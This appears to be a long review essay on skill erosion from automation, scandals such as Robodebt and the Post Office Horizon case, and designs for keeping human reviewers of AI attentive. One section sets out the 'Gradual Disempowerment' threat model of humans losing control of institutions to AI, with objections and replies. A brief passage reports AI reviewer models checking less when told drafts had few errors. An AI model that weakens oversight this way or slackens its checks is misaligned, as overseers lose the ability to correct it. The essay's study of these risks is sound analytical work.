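Organisations can lose a skill without noticing. *The Vicious Circles of Skill Erosion* (Rinta-Kahila, Penttinen and colleagues, 2023) describes an accounting firm whose staff had relied for years on software that automatically handled fixed assets, such as machines and buildings that a business keeps for a long time. Accountants spread the cost of these assets over several years, so a £10,000 machine expected to last five years might appear in the accounts as a cost of £2,000 a year. The work gets harder when the owner improves the machine, or sells it after 30 months. When the firm gave up the software, it found that its staff could no longer do the work themselves.

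Rinta-Kahila and colleagues describe a vicious circle. As the accountants relied more on the software, they and their managers became complacent. The accountants thought less about what they were doing, let their knowledge lapse and checked the results less closely. Their weaker skills then made them more dependent on the software. This decline could go unnoticed because the accounts still appeared on time, but the accountants remained responsible for figures they did not fully understand.

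This single case cannot show how common such losses are, but it suggests why they are hard to find in economic work. The Polish centres recorded every colonoscopy, so they could calculate an unaided detection rate. Few offices record how well their staff decide cases without software, and an office that always uses the software has no unaided decisions to record.

### How the loss passes to the next generation

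An accountant who has forgotten how to do a task can usually relearn it, and can ask an older colleague for help. Relearning is harder when the older colleagues have retired and their successors never learned the task. Bainbridge described this concern for process plants in 1983, and *Automation, AI, and the Intergenerational Transmission of Knowledge* (Ide, 2025) presents an economic model of a similar one.

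Ide writes about tacit knowledge, the practical know-how that people find hard to write down. Juniors acquire it by doing simple work alongside experienced colleagues. In a benefits office, for example, a senior officer might give a recruit the easy claims and correct her mistakes. If software can settle those claims more cheaply, the office saves the recruit's wages straight away. Years later, there are too few experienced officers, and much of the harm may fall on other offices or on people who have not yet started work. A recruit could offer to work for less in return for training, but neither she nor her employer has much reason to consider the benefit to the people she would later train.

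In Ide's model, competing firms automate more entry-level work than is good for society. Better automation raises output now but can leave later generations less skilled and reduce long-run growth. AI assistants can make up for some of the lost learning by helping people who missed it early on, but they may also give juniors less reason to learn.

There is some evidence that the process in the model happens in practice. Yao describes research by Beane (2019) on robotic surgery, in which an expert surgeon controls the operation from a console. Trainees became less necessary to the procedure, and the approved ways of learning surgery stopped working. Some trainees found other ways to learn. A profession may notice the problem and adapt, but in this case the trainees had to do much of the adapting themselves.

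### A model of skill and delegation

Park, Kim and Han (2026), in *The enrichment paradox*, try to predict when such losses become severe. Their paper is a preprint, which means that it has not necessarily passed peer review. They describe how a person's skill changes over time with this equation:

dH/dt = α(H + ε)(1 − H)(1 − D) − βHD

Here *H* is her skill, from 0 to 1, and *D* is the share of tasks she delegates to an AI system. The first term is learning, which happens at a rate α and only from the tasks she does herself. Learning is slow when she has little skill to build on and slows again as she approaches mastery. The small number ε lets someone with no skill start learning. The second term is forgetting, which happens at a rate β and increases with the share of tasks she delegates.

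Suppose a person's skill is 0.8, her learning and forgetting rates are both 0.05, and ε is 0.01. If she delegates a tenth of her tasks, she gains about 0.007 per time step from learning and loses 0.004 from forgetting, so she improves. If she delegates half, she gains 0.004 and loses 0.02, so she gets worse.

A second equation describes how much she delegates:

dD/dt = γ(K − H)(1 − D)D + δD(1 − D)D̄

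A person delegates more when the system's capability, *K*, exceeds her own and when the average share that other people delegate, D̄, is higher. If delegating lowers her skill, the gap between her and the system widens, and she delegates even more.

Park and colleagues simulated 100 such people over 200 time steps. When the system's capability was below 0.80, average skill stayed above 0.80. Average skill ended at 0.59 when capability was 0.85, at 0.16 when it was 0.90, and at 0.05 when it was 0.95. They place the threshold for this decline at a capability of about 0.85, or between 0.82 and 0.92 under other assumptions. The "paradox" is that a better system can leave people much less capable. Requiring the simulated people to do a fifth of their tasks without AI raised average skill at a capability of 0.90 only from 0.16 to 0.31.

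The threshold comes from the simulation, and nobody has observed it. In the equations alone, the change occurs at a capability of 1, but random variation between the simulated people makes it occur at a lower capability. The simulated people also start with a skill of about 0.8 and delegate more when the system is better than they are, so a threshold just above 0.8 may partly reflect their starting skill. Park and colleagues call the threshold a hypothesis.

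The data behind the model are also thin. Park and colleagues estimated forgetting rates from four earlier studies, using a single before-and-after change from each. One was the Polish colonoscopy study, which gave a rate of 2% a week. The Norwegian trial would have given a much lower rate. They also fitted the model to school mathematics scores from 15 countries, using internet adoption as a proxy for delegation. The fit was close, but much else changed in those countries over the same two decades, and Park and colleagues accept that the fit does not show causation.

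The paper's claim that the loss of skill is practically irreversible looks mistaken. The paper states that someone with no skill would need about 2,000 time steps without AI to reach a skill level of 0.5, and that a society might need centuries. But solving its equation with its own values gives about 92 steps, and another part of the paper reports a recovery time of 78. With a forgetting rate of 0.05, a person who delegates everything takes about 55 steps to fall from 0.8 to 0.05. Relearning in this model is slower than forgetting, but still feasible. People in the model stay dependent mainly because they keep delegating to a system that is better than they are.

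### Whether freed time builds other skills

Skill loss matters less if people use the time they save to get better at something else, an argument Van de Sande and colleagues make about colonoscopy. A doctor who can rely on AI to mark polyps might spend less effort watching every frame and more on exposing the whole bowel wall and deciding what to do about what she finds. They think this shift becomes unsafe only if hospitals fail to preserve the skills doctors need when the AI is absent or wrong.

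Park and colleagues tested the argument that people can put the time AI saves them into other skills. They gave each person two skills and a fixed amount of time. If AI takes over one skill and the person doesn't use the time saved, that skill collapses and the other stays the same. If she puts all the saved time into the other skill, the average of the two ends up modestly higher than before. But if AI is good at both, both collapse however she divides her time. So the argument holds only while there is something valuable that AI does badly.

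This result follows almost directly from the assumptions. The model includes only two skills, and the system is good at both, so people have no third skill to move to. Real occupations change, and people may take up work that did not exist before. The model also assumes that the two skills are independent and equally valuable. If an officer needs to understand simple claims to judge complicated ones, giving up the simple ones could damage the skill she was supposed to develop.

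Yao reviews some evidence that working with AI can make people more skilled. In a call-centre study by Brynjolfsson and colleagues (2025), workers who had used an AI assistant handled chats faster during outages than they had before they got it. Gaessler and Piezunka (2023) found that training with chess computers raised players' ratings by about 11 points a year, with most of the gains among weaker players. Autor and colleagues (2026) gave practising patent lawyers AI for three months and then set them a task without it. Senior lawyers did better than colleagues who had not had AI. Junior lawyers did no better on average, but more of them did either well or badly, possibly because some had learned from the AI and others had let it do the work.

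Yao's own study covers 10,419 users of Codeforces, a website for programming practice and contests, from 2018 to 2025. He could not see who used AI, so he looked for signs of it, such as solving more problems at the first attempt and making fewer quick corrections. After the release of ChatGPT, ordinary users who showed stronger signs improved more slowly, gaining about 18 fewer rating points, or 6% of the average gain. Among users who had qualified for elite contests that ban AI, the link was smaller and not statistically significant. Among recent entrants who reached the main university contest, programmers whose practice had shifted further towards this pattern were on teams that scored somewhat higher. Yao interprets this to mean that the qualifying rounds select people who use AI to practise more effectively. But programmers also solve more problems at the first attempt as they improve,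 with or without AI.

Most of these results support a narrower claim than the one made in the reply. The call-centre workers and chess players got better at the same task the computer helped them with, and a chess computer gives its opponent more practice instead of playing for her. None of the studies followed people who gave up one skill and measured whether they got better at another. The colonoscopy studies could have come closest, but they measured how often doctors found growths, not whether the doctors got better at deciding what to do about them.

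## How governments and firms come to depend on automated decisions

The accountants who gave up their fixed-assets software found that they no longer knew how to do the work. An institution can be just as dependent on software when its staff still have their skills, if it employs too few of them or if nobody has the authority to overrule the software.

An office can come to depend on an automated system without anyone choosing that outcome, through a series of decisions that each make sense given the one before. Suppose the benefits office buys its system to save money. Most of the saving comes from wages, so the office lets half its officers go and stops updating the manual they worked from. When the law changes, the supplier's programmers change the code. After a few such changes, the code is the only complete version of the rules, and officers can see what the software decided but not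 why. They presume it is right, and a claimant who disagrees has to prove it wrong. If the office later wants to decide claims by hand, it must hire and train officers, write the rules out again and perhaps reopen thousands of old cases.

Four public scandals followed parts of this path. Courts and official inquiries investigated all four, so they are unusually well documented. Because inquiries look at failures, the cases can show how dependence does harm but not how often.

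### Robodebt

Australia's Department of Human Services used to check the income that benefit recipients declared against tax records. Each year, compliance officers reviewed about 20,000 of the files with the largest discrepancies. An officer read the file, contacted the recipient and, if the figures still did not match, asked the employer exactly what it had paid.

In 2015 the government approved a replacement, later known as Robodebt. A public inquiry, the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme, reported in 2023, and the Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023) reprints its overview. The department planned to examine 866,857 possible overpayments from three financial years, mostly without involving an officer. This would have taken about 43 years at the old pace. The government expected the package that contained the scheme to save A$1.7 billion over five years, and the savings depended on keeping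 staff out of the process.

The scheme spread the earnings an employer had reported for a period evenly over its fortnights. Suppose a woman earned A$26,000 in six months and then claimed benefits for six months without work. If her employer gave the whole year as the period, the system recorded A$1,000 of income in every fortnight. She then appeared to have hidden A$1,000 in each of the 13 fortnights when she earned nothing. The law based entitlement on what a person actually earned in each fortnight, so she owed nothing.

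The department's letters left it to recipients to explain the discrepancy online. If they did not reply, or simply confirmed the annual figure, the system averaged their income and raised a debt, sometimes with a 10% penalty. Some debts went back five years, although the department's website had told people to keep payslips for six months. Staff deliberately left the compliance division's telephone number off the letters. In the 2015 pilots only about 40% of recipients got in touch, so the department could have predicted that averaging would settle most cases.

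At the peak in 2017, the department sent 20,000 debt notices a week, according to the Australian Greens' *Robodebt*. The New Daily (2023) reported that the department wrongfully recovered more than A$750 million from 381,000 people.

As early as 2014, lawyers in the Department of Social Services, which was responsible for the policy, warned that averaging might not be lawful. Tenille Collins, an assistant director in the compliance branch, objected to the lack of testing, as Macdonald (2023) recounts in *Frank and fearless advice in the robodebt royal commission final report*. Other public servants told the inquiry that they felt silenced when they raised concerns, and some left.

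Their warnings had little effect, partly because other officials hid the problem. The proposal that went to Cabinet did not mention averaging and falsely stated that the department would not change how it assessed income. The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) found that one official had intentionally misled colleagues while they prepared the proposal, and another had intentionally misled the Ombudsman in 2017. It cleared four other people of corrupt conduct. The Ombudsman concluded in April 2017 that the scheme was lawful, and the scheme continued until the Solicitor-General advised in 2019 that it was not.

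The main causes of this were an unlawful rule, dishonesty and a political demand for savings. Over-reliance explains fairly little of it. The software did what its designers intended, and an officer who checked its sums would have found them correct. In 2015 the department ran a manual version of the scheme, in which staff relied on the same tax data when recipients did not respond. Automation made it possible to apply the rule to hundreds of thousands of people and removed the officer who would have telephoned an employer. It also made the rule hard to change. iTnews' *Robodebt report calls for automated decision-making review body* quotes the inquiry's description of the system as "extremely rigid" once programmers had coded the rules.

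### The Dutch childcare benefits affair

The Dutch tax authority paid childcare benefits in advance and checked afterwards whether parents were entitled to them. From 2013 it used a statistical model to score applications for risk, and officials reviewed those with the highest scores. Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) reports that these officials were not told why an application had scored highly. In 2020 the Dutch Data Protection Authority found that the model's use of nationality as a risk factor was unlawful and discriminatory.

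The worst harm came after a review, when the authority often reclaimed the whole year's benefit from parents who could not document part of their childcare costs. A family that had received €10,000 might have to return all of it because it could not prove that it had paid a €200 contribution. Tens of thousands of parents faced wrongful demands or accusations of fraud. In its report *Ongekend onrecht* ("Unprecedented injustice", 2020), a parliamentary committee blamed the tax authority, ministers, the parliament that had passed the law, and the administrative courts that had upheld this strict reading of it for years. The government resigned in January 2021.

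In 2017 the National Ombudsman criticised the authority's treatment of 232 families, and one of the authority's own lawyers, Sandra Palmen, advised it in a memo to compensate parents. Her superiors did not follow the advice. The country's highest administrative court dropped the all-or-nothing reading in October 2019.

The model influenced whom officials investigated, and they may have trusted its scores too much. But even a more sceptical official would have applied the all-or-nothing rule to any family with incomplete papers. Officials had also started some of the harshest investigations themselves, by targeting every customer of a childcare agency they suspected of fraud.

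### Michigan's MiDAS

In October 2013, Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency started using MiDAS, a system from outside suppliers that could find a claimant guilty of fraud without any human decision. The agency reportedly cut about a third of its staff around the same time.

MiDAS checked claimants' records against employers' records. Like Robodebt, it sometimes spread earnings evenly, in this case over the weeks of a quarter, and so recorded income in weeks when people had none. When it found a discrepancy, it sent a questionnaire, often to an online account that the claimant had stopped using. If the claimant didn't reply within about ten days, the system could record fraud. State law allowed a penalty of four times the overpayment, so someone overpaid by US$1,000 could owe US$5,000 before interest. The agency could take the money from wages and tax refunds.

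The agency later reviewed its fraud findings from these years, and its figures allow a rare comparison:

| How the agency reached the fraud finding | Findings reviewed | Share overturned |
|---|---|---|
| By computer alone | 40,195 | 85% |
| With some human involvement | 22,589 | 44% |

Findings that involved staff were wrong far less often, but 44% is still a terrible error rate for accusations of fraud. The agency did not assign cases to the two groups at random, so the gap may partly reflect easier cases. The second row is nevertheless the best sign of over-reliance in any of the four scandals, because staff took part in nearly 10,000 findings that the agency later overturned, and many of those files must have contained too little evidence of intent to deceive.

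The law made matters worse because the fourfold penalty applied however the agency reached its finding. But no law required the agency to treat an unanswered questionnaire as proof of fraud. The agency stopped making fully automatic findings in 2015, after claimants sued. In 2022 the Michigan Supreme Court held in *Bauserman v. Unemployment Insurance Agency* that people could seek damages from the state, and the state agreed to pay US$20 million.

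### The Post Office and Horizon

Horizon, the accounting software that the British Post Office began to install in its branches in 1999, differs from the other three systems because it made no decisions about people. The company that became Fujitsu's British arm supplied it. Subpostmasters, who ran most branches as independent businesses, entered their transactions, and Horizon calculated how much cash they should have. If they had less, the Post Office required them to make up the difference, and it often accused them of theft or false accounting.

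Some of the reported shortfalls were false. At one branch in 2015, the software recorded a single delivery of £8,000 four times, which produced an apparent shortfall of £24,000. A subpostmaster could see the total but not the data that would have explained it. Fujitsu's engineers had access to that data and kept records of known errors. They could also alter branch accounts remotely, which the Post Office denied for years.

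Prosecutors obtained more than 900 convictions in cases involving Horizon evidence, about 700 of them in prosecutions by the Post Office. In *Bates v Post Office* (2019), the High Court found that the original version of Horizon was not "remotely robust". In *Hamilton v Post Office* (2021), the Court of Appeal quashed 39 convictions and found that the Post Office had in effect reversed the burden of proof by treating a shortfall shown by Horizon as a real loss that the accused had to disprove.

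English law had made this easier. Until 2000, a prosecutor who relied on computer records had to show that the computer was working properly. Parliament repealed the requirement, and courts went back to presuming that a computer worked unless someone produced evidence that it did not. Subpostmasters could hardly produce such evidence, because the Post Office and Fujitsu held the records.

Over-reliance probably explains much of what Post Office investigators did in the early years, when they took figures from the Horizon accounting system as proof. It explains less of what managers did later, when they had old convictions and the organisation's finances to protect. In 2013 a barrister, Simon Clarke, advised the Post Office that a Fujitsu engineer who had given expert evidence had failed to disclose bugs he knew about. The Post Office was still defending Horizon in court in 2019. Sir Wyn Williams,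 who chaired the public inquiry, concluded in 2025 that senior Post Office staff knew, or should have known, that the original version of Horizon could make errors.

### Why it becomes expensive to go back

The most obvious cost of returning to manual decisions is staff. Once the Australian department had planned for hundreds of thousands of reviews, it could not simply return to a method that handled 20,000 a year. Doing fewer reviews would have meant giving up savings the government had already budgeted for.

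Correcting past decisions can cost even more. A department that admits its method was wrong casts doubt on every case the method has settled, so each new decision gives it more reason to defend the system. APRA (2024), Australia's financial regulator, notes in its summary of the inquiry that after a class action the government reduced to zero all debts based on averaging. The Royal Commission counted the cost of running the scheme, hiring experts to repair it, investigating it, settling the class action and cancelling the debts. The Australian Greens cite its estimate of a net loss of A$565 million on a scheme meant to save well over A$1 billion. In Britain, compensation to subpostmasters had passed £1 billion by mid-2025.

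In 2025, more than five years after the High Court judgment, the Post Office was still running its branches on Horizon and paying the supplier, Fujitsu, because its attempt to build a replacement had run into problems. It could not return to paper accounts either, because banks and other companies had connected their services to the network.

The Australian Government's *Government Response* promises to put humans "back at the centre" of public services. Carney argues in *Access to Welfare Justice after the Robodebt Royal Commission* that the reforms protect individual rights better but do little about the more powerful structural causes. An agency under pressure to save money could still replace its officers with software and end up in a similar position.

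### When many firms use one system

The US rental market shows a different kind of dependence. RealPage, a Texas company, sells software that recommends rents to landlords. In 2024 the US Department of Justice sued the company, alleging that competing landlords gave it confidential data, which its software used to recommend rents to all of them. The department put RealPage's share of the market for such software at about 80%. According to the complaint, the software could accept its own recommendations automatically, but property managers had to justify rejecting one.

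Accounts differ on how closely landlords followed RealPage's rent recommendations. Former employees told the news organisation ProPublica in 2022 that landlords adopted as many as 90% of them, while the company has given much lower figures. The economists Sophie Calder-Wang and Gi Heung Kim found that buildings using rent-setting software adjusted rents more quickly to changes in demand, which can be efficient. They also estimated that coordination between users raised rents by about US$25 a month per flat. In a proposed settlement in November 2025, RealPage agreed to stop using competitors' current confidential data to set rents.

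A landlord who accepted every rent the software recommended may not have been over-relying on it, because higher rents benefited him. His tenants paid those rents and also lost the protection that competition normally gives them, since a tenant who rejected one landlord's price might find that the next landlord had used the same software.

Firms that use the same system can also make the same mistakes. Suppose ten lenders each wrongly reject 5% of sound applicants. If their mistakes are independent, almost no sound applicant is rejected by all ten. If they all use the same scoring system, 5% of sound applicants cannot get a loan from any of them. Each lender's error rate is 5% in both cases, so none would notice the difference in its own records. *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2021) shows mathematically that firms can make worse decisions overall when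 they all adopt one algorithm, even if it is more accurate than any method they used before.

### A language model at the Department of Veterans Affairs

Language models let an agency automate judgements that nobody has written down as rules. In June 2025 ProPublica reported that the Department of Government Efficiency, the Trump administration's cost-cutting team, had used one to judge which contracts the US Department of Veterans Affairs could do without. The program, written by an engineer, gave the model only about the first 10,000 characters of each contract. The model estimated that roughly 1,100 contracts were worth US$34 million each, when some were worth only tens of thousands of dollars.

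The program marked more than 2,000 contracts for possible cancellation, and the department had cancelled at least two dozen of them by the time of ProPublica's report. Staff reviewed the list before the department cancelled anything, but they sometimes had only hours to defend a contract. The engineer told ProPublica that his code had made mistakes and that nobody should follow its output without checking. It is unclear how many of these contracts the department would have cancelled anyway, so the case does not show that the program caused the cancellations.

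It does show how quickly the burden of proof can shift. Once a contract was on the list, staff had to explain why the department needed it, and a short deadline gave them little chance to do so. Mitchell and colleagues describe a similar imbalance with AI agents, where developers leave nearly all the checking to users but rarely give them the means to do it well.

### The argument of "Gradual Disempowerment"

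In each of these cases, people outside the institution could still sue, vote or complain to a newspaper. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that if institutions no longer needed those people, humanity could permanently lose its influence over the economy, culture and the state. In the paper's account, this could happen even if no AI system tried to seize power and each one did roughly what its owner asked.

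One argument is that competition pushes firms to depend on automated decisions. A firm that makes people check every decision is slower and has higher costs than a rival that lets AI systems decide, so it loses business. AI systems can be copied, work without rest and are subject to fewer rules than employees. If firms expect a job to disappear, they stop training people for it, which makes them need the AI sooner. Governments also compete with one another, and they have a further motive to use AI because officials and soldiers can refuse an order, while an AI system under a government's control presumably would not.

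Institutions serve people partly because people vote and choose what to buy, but Kulveit and colleagues think that institutions' dependence on people's work, though less visible, may matter more. Governments need taxpayers, administrators and soldiers, and have often granted schooling and political rights to get them. In the United States, about 60% of national income goes to labour, and consumer spending makes up about 70% of the economy. If AI did most of the work, people would account for a smaller share of income and spending, and governments could get their revenue from AI companies. Kulveit and colleagues compare this with states that live on oil revenue, which need less from their citizens and tend to give them less say.

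Kulveit and colleagues argue that relying on a healthy institution to correct a failing one moves the problem instead of solving it. If governments taxed AI companies and gave everyone an income, for example, people would depend on the state for their living just as the state depended less on them. Companies that grow rich from AI can also influence governments by using their money to shape laws and public opinion.

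The paper offers historical comparisons and a chain of reasoning, but no estimate of how likely the outcome is. The cases above only partly support its argument. They fit the claim that pressure to save money leads institutions to delegate, and most of the victims were people on benefits, from whom governments needed little. Horizon fits less well, because the Post Office prosecuted subpostmasters even though it needed them to run its branches.

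### Objections and replies

The essay *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* accepts that most people might lose power but doubts that everyone would. Even if wages disappeared, people would still own companies, land and computers. AI systems could invest on the owners' behalf, and the owners would receive the income. On this view, unless the AI systems are misaligned, meaning they pursue aims their owners do not share, the danger is that a small group ends up with nearly everything.

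Kulveit replied below the essay that ownership is only as secure as the state that enforces it. Unlike someone who can work, a person who lives entirely on investments cannot recover from losing them. He also doubts that formal control brings real control. Britain's tax office collects revenue in the King's name, but the King has almost no say in how the government spends it. His co-author David Duvenaud made a similar point in an interview with Wilbin, saying that English aristocrats owned the land and had the political connections, yet mostly missed out on the wealth of the Industrial Revolution.

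The history of the monarchy is a weaker example than it first appears, because it looks more like an open seizure of power than a gradual one. As a commenter on the essay points out, kings noticed that they were losing power. Charles I fought a civil war and was executed, and James II was overthrown.

The essay also asks why the few dozen people who run the leading states and AI companies would let themselves lose control when they could agree to slow down, especially if they had truthful AI advisers to warn them. Kulveit rejects the idea that a few dozen people are in charge. He thinks the head of a large institution often serves it more than directs it, and he expects the institution's AI systems to serve it too. Leaders might also accept a bargain that makes them rich and powerful for now but means they lose control later, which would put pressure on their rivals to do the same. Neither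 side has much evidence. Who is right depends on how strong competition would be and how easily rivals could reach an agreement, and the paper does not estimate either.

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that the scenario leaves out conflict. Kulveit and colleagues describe feedback that worsens the loss of influence, but he thinks they neglect feedback that would slow it, such as protest, political movements and changes in what people think AI is for. The scandals give him some support, since claimants, subpostmasters, lawyers and journalists eventually forced each institution to change course. Kulveit and colleagues do consider whether people would notice and organise, but they answer that the same pressures would also weaken the means of resistance, because AI could help a state predict and prevent protest.

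Delegation might also be good for people. The essay argues that refusing to hand decisions to AI systems that are wiser and better motivated than we are could be a grave mistake. In *When Autonomy Breaks*, Krook (2025) considers AI that acts in humanity's best interests and still thinks people would be worse off, like adults whom a court has placed under a guardian. He expects institutions to start resisting human decisions because the AI's decisions are better. But he assumes that no benefit can make up for lost autonomy, so his argument will not persuade anyone who would accept some loss of control in return for better medical care or fairer courts.

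Finally, the essay suggests that a gradual problem leaves time to respond, and that people will understand it better once it has begun. This is reasonable for harms that are easy to see and inexpensive to reverse, but Robodebt's harms were hard to see and expensive to reverse. Government lawyers identified the legal problem before the scheme began, yet undoing the scheme still took about five years, a class action and more than half a billion dollars, in a country whose courts and elections were working normally.

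## Lowering accuracy to keep reviewers attentive

Once an organisation depends on a system, going back is slow and expensive, so it makes sense to look for ways to keep staff attentive from the start. One proposal is to give them a less accurate system, in the hope that they will check more and catch enough errors to outweigh the additional ones. (Capping accuracy across a whole economy is a separate idea, which a later section covers.)

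### When a less reliable system pays

*The Allocation of Decision Authority to Human and Artificial Intelligence* (Athey, Bryan and Gans, 2020) sets out the economic argument. In its model, an organisation must choose a project without knowing which is best. Its AI system identifies the best one with probability *E*. An employee also searches, and the harder she works, the more likely she is to find the project she prefers.

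If the system has the final say, the organisation needs the employee's proposal only when the system finds nothing. Her work therefore matters with probability 1 − *E*, and she has less reason to work as the system improves. In the simplest version of the model, her own chance of success is also 1 − *E*, and the organisation's expected benefit is:

E + α(1 − E)²

Suppose the best project is worth 1 to the organisation and the employee's preferred project is worth 0.8. Without a system, the employee always finds her project and the organisation gets 0.80. With a system that succeeds half the time, she also succeeds only half the time, and the expected benefit falls to 0.70. The system has to succeed 75% of the time for the expected benefit to return to 0.80.

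This version makes the case for a weak system look strong because it assumes that an employee working alone never fails. More generally, Athey and colleagues show that a better system always benefits the organisation if the employee's effort changes little in response, or if her preferences differ greatly from the organisation's. The organisation can also get more effort from her without making the system worse, by giving her the final say.

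Their paper also describes "antagonistic AI", a system biased towards choices the employee dislikes, so that she works harder to avoid them. Stanford HAI's *When the Best AI Isn't Necessarily the Best AI* (2020) gives the example of hiring managers who favour people like themselves. If an unbiased system recommended other candidates, the managers might read every application attentively to find grounds for overruling the system, which the firm would not want.

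### An experiment with recruiters

Dell'Acqua's 2022 working paper, *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, tested a similar idea on professional recruiters. In his model, a recruiter sees the system's assessment of a candidate and either follows it or makes the effort to find out the truth. She makes the effort only when the assessment leaves her unsure. A more precise system leaves her unsure less often, so she investigates fewer candidates.

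Suppose half the candidates are good, and the recruiter weighs the effort of investigating one at a tenth of the value of a correct decision. The model implies that with a system that is right 75% of the time, she investigates 80% of candidates and gets 1.0% of decisions wrong. If the system is right 87.5% of the time, she investigates 41% and gets 1.6% wrong. At about 94%, she investigates 20% and gets 1.1% wrong, and her errors keep falling after that. The recruiter gains from each improvement because the effort she saves matters more to her than any extra errors. As in the model by Huang and colleagues, only an employer with more at stake than the recruiter loses out.

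Dell'Acqua hired 181 recruiters at their usual hourly rates, with a bonus of up to $20 for accuracy. Each judged 44 applications for a software engineering job and decided whom to interview, based only on mathematical ability. He built the applications from an international survey that had tested people's mathematics, so he knew the right decisions. He randomly assigned the recruiters to four groups. One had no AI system, and the others had systems that were right about 75% of the time, about 85% of the time, or always. The instructions described how accurate each system was.

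The recruiters judged four applications alone and then eight with their system, and learned after each one whether they were right. The main results come from the remaining 32 applications, on which the recruiters got no feedback, and exclude 19 recruiters who failed an attention check.

| System | Recommendations followed | Correct decisions | Score including confidence (1–10) | Seconds per application |
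|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 72.3% | 7.08 | 20.2 |
| About 75% accurate | 53% | 75.4% | 7.37 | 30.2 |
| About 85% accurate | 74% | 74.4% | 7.16 | 18.8 |
| Always right | 85% | 84.8% | 7.84 | 18.8 |

(For accuracy, score and time, the table adds the estimated effect of each system to the average for recruiters without one.)

The headline result, that people did better with a worse system, depends on how one measures accuracy. The share of correct decisions was one percentage point higher among recruiters with the 75% system than among those with the 85% system, but this difference could easily be due to chance (p = 0.52). The evidence is stronger for the score that also took account of how confident recruiters were in each decision, though still borderline (p = 0.05 or 0.06, depending on the statistical controls).

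The evidence on time is much stronger. Recruiters with the 75% system spent about ten seconds longer on each application than recruiters without a system, but they did not open significantly more sections of it. Recruiters with the 85% system took about as long as those without one, so there is little sign that the better system made people work less than they normally would.

The systems' effects seemed to depend on recruiters' experience. Among the 72% of recruiters who reported considerable experience, the 75% system raised accuracy by 3.1 percentage points and the 85% system by 1.0. Among the others, the gains were 0.4 and 2.5 points. Dell'Acqua suggests that experienced recruiters think more independently, which helps when the system is often wrong and hurts when it is always right. These estimates are imprecise, particularly for the smaller group. Dell'Acqua also claims that recruiters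 with the 75% system learned to work with it and improved, but their advantage over recruiters without a system was about the same in the first 16 applications (3.3 points) as in the last 16 (3.1).

### Criticism and later tests

Jason Collins points out in his blog post *Human-AI collaboration* (2024) that the 85% system would have done much better without the recruiters, who reduced its accuracy to about 74%. He concludes that firms should take people out of simple prediction tasks like this one instead of trying to keep them attentive.

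The published averages support him. For every 1,000 candidates, the 85%-accurate system made 150 mistakes. The averages imply that recruiters corrected roughly 80 of these but overturned roughly 180 correct recommendations. Most of their errors therefore came from rejecting good advice, which is the opposite of over-reliance. For the 75%-accurate system, the same calculation implies that recruiters corrected about 95% of its mistakes, which is hard to believe of people who were right only 72% of the time on their own. Some of the reported averages may therefore not measure what they seem to.

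Collins also notes that the instructions differed in more than the accuracy figure. They described the 85% system as performing "very well" and making "a few" mistakes, while the 75% system performed "well" and made "some" mistakes. This wording might explain the results better than the numbers. If so, a firm could keep the better system and describe it more cautiously. He doubts that the difference in accuracy would replicate, but is more optimistic about the differences in time and effort.

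Later studies tested related claims but did not repeat the experiment. In *Bias in the Loop* (2025), crowdworkers checked an AI system's suggestions, and the error rate in the first screens they saw had no clear association with their performance. The paper suggests that they were already working hard. *Counting the Bandages* (2026) found the predicted effect in AI models that reviewed another model's drafts. The reviewers could look up facts, and nine lookups were enough to check every line. They made more lookups when told that the drafts contained more errors. When the true error rate was 30% but the researchers told them it was 3%, they made about seven fewer lookups. The paper warns that this is not direct evidence about people.

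Dell'Acqua treats lowering a system's quality as only one option, and also suggests stronger incentives and more engaging tasks. *Is AI Making Your Team Lazy?*, a later article from his institution, the HBS AI Institute, stresses that he does not recommend simply deploying worse systems.

### A toy example

The following example uses invented figures to show when lowering accuracy could work. A benefits system gets a share *u* of claims wrong, and an officer reviews its decisions. Catching a share *c* of the errors costs her c²/2 units of effort per claim. Each error she catches is worth 4 units to her, but more than that to the office and the claimant. Her expected gain per claim is 4uc − c²/2, which is highest when c = 4u. She therefore catches a share 4u of the errors, and the share of claims that are still wrong afterwards is:

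u(1 − 4u)

| System accuracy | System errors per 1,000 claims | Share the officer catches | Errors left per 1,000 claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 200 | 80% | 40 |
| 90% | 100 | 40% | 60 |
| 95% | 50 | 20% | 40 |
| 98% | 20 | 8% | about 18 |

Improving the system from 80% to 90% accuracy raises the final error rate from 4% to 6%, because the officer checks less and this outweighs the system's improvement. The final error rate returns to 4% at 95% accuracy and falls to about 1.8% at 98%. Reducing accuracy to 80% therefore helps only if the system is currently between 80% and 95% accurate. If it is 98% accurate, the reduction would more than double the final error rate.

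Even in this range, the calculated gain assumes that the officer never overturns a correct decision. Lowering accuracy from 90% to 80% leaves 20 fewer errors per 1,000 claims, so the gain disappears if her extra checking leads her to overturn 20 more correct decisions. The recruiters' results suggest that this is a serious risk. The formula also implies that a system with 75% accuracy would leave no errors, but no real reviewer would catch every error.

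Better incentives could reduce errors as much as lowering the system's accuracy. If each error caught were worth 6 units to the officer instead of 4, she would catch 60% of the 90% system's errors and leave 4% of claims wrong, the same as with the 80% system. She would also spend less effort, 0.18 units per claim instead of 0.32. At 8 units per error caught, she would leave 2% of claims wrong.

But the incentives needed grow as systems improve. For the officer to keep catching 60% of errors, catching each one would have to be worth 12 units to her at 95% accuracy and 30 units at 98%. *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox* (2026) proves a more general result for people who label data with an AI assistant's help. If their pay depends only on the accuracy of the finished work, the cost of getting a given level of effort from them grows without limit as the assistant approaches perfection,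 because their work looks good whether or not they check it. The paper builds on a similar result by Bastani and Cachon (2025).

There is also some doubt about whether bonuses work. In *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025), raters without AI assistance were right 68.9% of the time with a bonus for accuracy and 67.3% without one, a difference that was not statistically significant. The bonus seemed to help more on cases the AI model got wrong (67.1% against 61.4%, p = 0.049). The bonus did not significantly change overall accuracy for raters with AI assistance.

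The officer in the example knows how accurate the system is. *The Scaling Paradox in Human–AI Collaboration* (Qi and Wang, 2026) models a worker who may be wrong about this. She has limited time and must decide how much effort to put into each project. If she judges the AI correctly, a better AI always increases their joint output, because she uses the time she saves to complete more projects. If she overrates it, she withdraws too much effort, and over some range a better AI lowers output. Correcting her beliefs should then help, with no need to make the AI worse. The toy example gives a more pessimistic result partly because it counts only errors and not the time the officer saves.

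### Sending people only the uncertain cases

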